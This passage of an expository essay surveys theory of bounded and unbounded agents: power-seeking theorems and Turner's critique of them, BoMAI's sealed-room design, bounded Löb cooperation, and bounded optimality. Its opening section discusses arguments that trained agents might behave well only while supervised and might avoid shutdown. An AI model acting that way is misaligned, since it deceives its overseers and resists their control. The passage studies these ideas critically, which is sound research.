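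Other papers make the case for trained systems in more detail. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking, because an agent with such goals would behave well while it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) gives a theorem about all the reward functions that agree with the rewards an agent received in training. Suppose one of these functions makes it best to accept shutdown in a new situation. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another new state, which the agent can visit repeatedly, leaves the training rewards unchanged. If the agent cares enough about the future, avoiding shutdown is now better.

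To apply this to a real system, we must also assume that training gives the agent one of these reward functions as its goal, and that training doesn't strongly favour the ones that make shutdown attractive. The theorem can't establish either assumption, since it only describes which goals are compatible with the training data.

Turner later criticised this whole line of work, including his own. In the 2024 memo *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he writes that he "personally misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems". He blames the assumption that reinforcement learning produces agents that try to maximise reward. He argues that in modern training, the reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network. A reward function therefore needn't be the trained agent's goal.

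He also refers to his two papers as "irrelevant counting arguments". The memo explains the problem with such arguments through an example from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who consider a network that learns to add. There are $10^8$ pairs of numbers with up to four digits. A function that fits the training examples can give any of about 20,000 answers to each pair outside the training set, so almost all such functions are wrong on nearly all of those pairs. Yet trained networks learn to add, because training doesn't pick a function at random from those that fit.

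The criticism is a convincing objection to generalizing from "most reward functions" to "most trained agents". It doesn't refute the theorems or show that trained agents won't seek power. The memo also sets aside systems that developers deliberately train to be agentic and autonomous, which are the most likely to choose between outcomes in the way the retargetability theorem requires.

Even for an agent with goals of the right kind, the theorems may predict little. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that an agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they give, because each may open up different opportunities. The paper argues that instrumental convergence is more informative when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, since that option outranks the others for almost any goal.

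### Why start with unbounded agents?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended the study of unbounded agents, which he calls the "methodology of unbounded analysis". He argues that if we can't say how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power, we are probably still confused about what the problem is. Chess is his main example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly by searching every line of play to the end. Its first move would take more than $10^{90}$ years, but engineers learned from the design what a practical chess program had to approximate.

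*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) takes this approach to power-seeking. It describes BoMAI, a variant of AIXI that works in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI maximizes only the reward in the current episode, which ends when the operator opens the door. By the time BoMAI could affect the outside world, it has already received all of that reward.

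BoMAI sometimes lets a human mentor choose its actions, more often when it expects to learn more. If its hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor while asking for help less and less. Under a further assumption, it also learns that influencing the outside world can't increase its reward. Cohen and colleagues describe BoMAI as "not remotely tractable", but hope its design will help people build agents that are both safe and tractable.

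The rules for moving between classes suggest which parts of the BoMAI argument could hold for bounded agents. If the room is sealed, no policy can affect the outside world until the rewards are in, so that part still holds. But the proof that BoMAI learns this fact relies on an enormous set of hypotheses. An agent with a smaller set might never consider the true hypothesis, and could wrongly come to believe that influencing the outside world increases its reward.

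Researchers often design an agent that would make the right choice given enough time, and then look for ways to speed it up. Russell and Subramanian suspect, though they say they can't prove it, that such designs are poor starting points for the best agent a real machine can run.

Yudkowsky's method suits chess unusually well, because a search that stops early is a weaker version of the perfect player. But studying the unbounded optimum wouldn't have suggested the best memoryless cart, which succeeds by randomizing its moves. The optimal cart makes round trips and never needs to randomize, so the memoryless cart isn't a weaker version of it.

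### Cooperation with a limit on proofs

Sometimes one can prove a version of a result about unbounded agents that holds for bounded ones. For example, suppose two programs play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and can read each other's source code. Each program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects.

Löb's theorem implies that the two programs cooperate, rather than wait for each other, if their searches are unlimited. By this theorem, a proof system that can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true" can also prove $P$. Let $P$ be the statement that both programs cooperate. If $P$ were provable, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates, and both would cooperate. The system can prove this conditional, so it can prove $P$. The programs then find the proof and cooperate.

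A program that reads only proofs of up to $k$ symbols may miss it. The unbounded theorem shows that some proof exists, which doesn't imply that a short one does. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, closes this gap. Write $\Box_m P$ for "$P$ has a proof of at most $m$ symbols", and let $P(k)$ be a statement about the search limit $k$. Then for a suitable function $f$,

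$$\text{if}\;\; \vdash \forall k\,\big(\Box_{f(k)} P(k) \to P(k)\big), \quad \text{then}\;\; \vdash \forall k > \hat k\;\, P(k) \;\;\text{for some threshold } \hat k,$$

where $\vdash$ means that the system can prove what follows. There are two main conditions:

- The system must be able to prove facts about its own proofs without too much extra length. Showing that a proof of $m$ symbols exists should take a number of symbols roughly proportional to $m$.
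- The limit $f(k)$ must then grow faster than any multiple of $\log k$. Writing down the number $k$ takes about $\log k$ digits, and the proofs used in the argument grow at about that rate.

For the two programs, the limit is $k$ itself, which easily grows fast enough. If the necessary proof took $1{,}000 \log_2 k$ symbols, it would fit within the limit once $k$ was above about 13,750. Below that threshold, the theorem does not apply, and the programs may defect.

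Earlier designs achieved cooperation by having each program check whether the other's code was identical to its own, which fails if the two differ by even a harmless edit. The programs in Critch's result can cooperate despite being written differently. However, the result bounds only the length of the proofs, and the time an exhaustive search takes grows exponentially with that length. For example, there are about $10^{4{,}139}$ binary strings of 13,750 symbols. The theorem removes the need for an infinite search, but using it in practice requires a faster way to find the proof.

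### Optimality for a given machine

Another approach is to define optimality for the bounded class from the start. Russell and Subramanian begin with a machine $M$ and the finite set $L_M$ of programs it can run. A program is bounded-optimal in an environment $E$ if it achieves the highest value in this set:

$$l^* \in \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, E).$$

Because the set of programs is finite, a bounded-optimal program always exists. A program's value already accounts for the time it spends computing, since the environment keeps changing while it runs. The argument for optimising programs rather than individual computations is that choosing the best computation for each decision can take longer than the decision itself.

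They illustrate the idea with a simple model of an automated mail sorter. Suppose the sorter has two programs for reading addresses. The quick one takes one second and is right 70% of the time, while the careful one takes three seconds and is right 95% of the time. The sorter must route each letter before the next one arrives, and the next one is equally likely to arrive after two or four seconds. Letters without a reading go to the wrong place.

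| Program | Letters routed correctly |
|---|---|
| Quick reader only | 70% |
| Careful reader only | 47.5% |
| Quick reader, then careful reader if time allows | 82.5% |

Running both is the best choice here. On a machine twice as fast, the careful reader would always finish in time, and using it alone would get 95% right. The best program therefore depends on the hardware and on the timing of the letters, and a designer may have to start again when either changes. For a class of simple machines, Russell and Subramanian show how to find the best program efficiently. In general the search could take a great deal of computation, which the definition doesn't count because the search takes place before the agent starts work.

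They also propose a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if there is some constant $c$ such that, on all sufficiently hard problems, the program running on a machine $c$ times faster does at least as well as the best program on the original machine. This makes it possible to build programs that meet the standard under any time pressure.

Suppose we have the best program for each deadline of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, but don't know the actual deadline. We run them in order and keep the latest answer. The first four programs take 15 seconds in total, or 3.75 seconds on a machine four times faster. If the deadline is five seconds, the faster machine will have an answer from the eight-second program by then, which is at least as good as anything the original machine could produce in five seconds. Running four times faster is enough to guarantee this for any deadline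 of at least one second.

The drawback of this flexibility is that the constant can be very large, so a program that needs a machine a million times faster to match the best program can still be asymptotically bounded-optimal. The standard also gives no guarantee for easy problems.

### Charging for computation or limiting it

Game theorists model players with limited resources in two main ways, and *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) applies both to decisions by a single agent. In the first, which goes back to Ariel Rubinstein, the agent can choose any Turing machine, but its utility is reduced according to the machine's complexity, such as its running time. The second, which goes back to Abraham Neyman, limits the agent's computation, usually by requiring the agent to be a finite automaton, but doesn't reduce its utility for computation within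 that limit.

The cart illustrates both approaches. With a limit of one node, its best policy is the random one worth 1.46. With no limit but a penalty for each node, the second node adds 1.16 to the cart's value, so it is worth adding if the penalty is less than that. A penalty, unlike a fixed limit, can therefore explain why an agent uses only part of the memory it could have.

Familiar theorems can also fail when computation is penalised. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, two players are in equilibrium if both choose at random. Suppose randomising carries a small penalty. Against any opponent, some fixed move does at least as well as a random choice and avoids the penalty, so no player randomises in equilibrium. But if both players use fixed moves, at least one can gain by switching. The game therefore has no equilibrium, although John Nash's theorem guarantees one when randomising carries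 no penalty.

This approach works only if the costs are known. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), which develops it for games, assumes that agents understand the cost of each Turing machine and can assign probabilities to statements such as "this machine will halt within 10,000 steps". Working out those probabilities also takes computation. The paper suggests including that computation in the agent's costs, but notes that it is then unclear what "optimal" means for an agent that hasn't worked out its own probabilities or utilities.

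Limiting agents to automata avoids this problem, because the class of policies is explicit and an agent needn't reason about the resources it uses. Halpern and colleagues describe a simple algorithm for automata that provably becomes optimal as the number of states increases, on a problem that represents several situations of interest. That guarantee concerns the limit, so it alone doesn't determine how far an automaton with ten states would fall short of optimal. Counting states also ignores running time, as it does for any finite-state controller.
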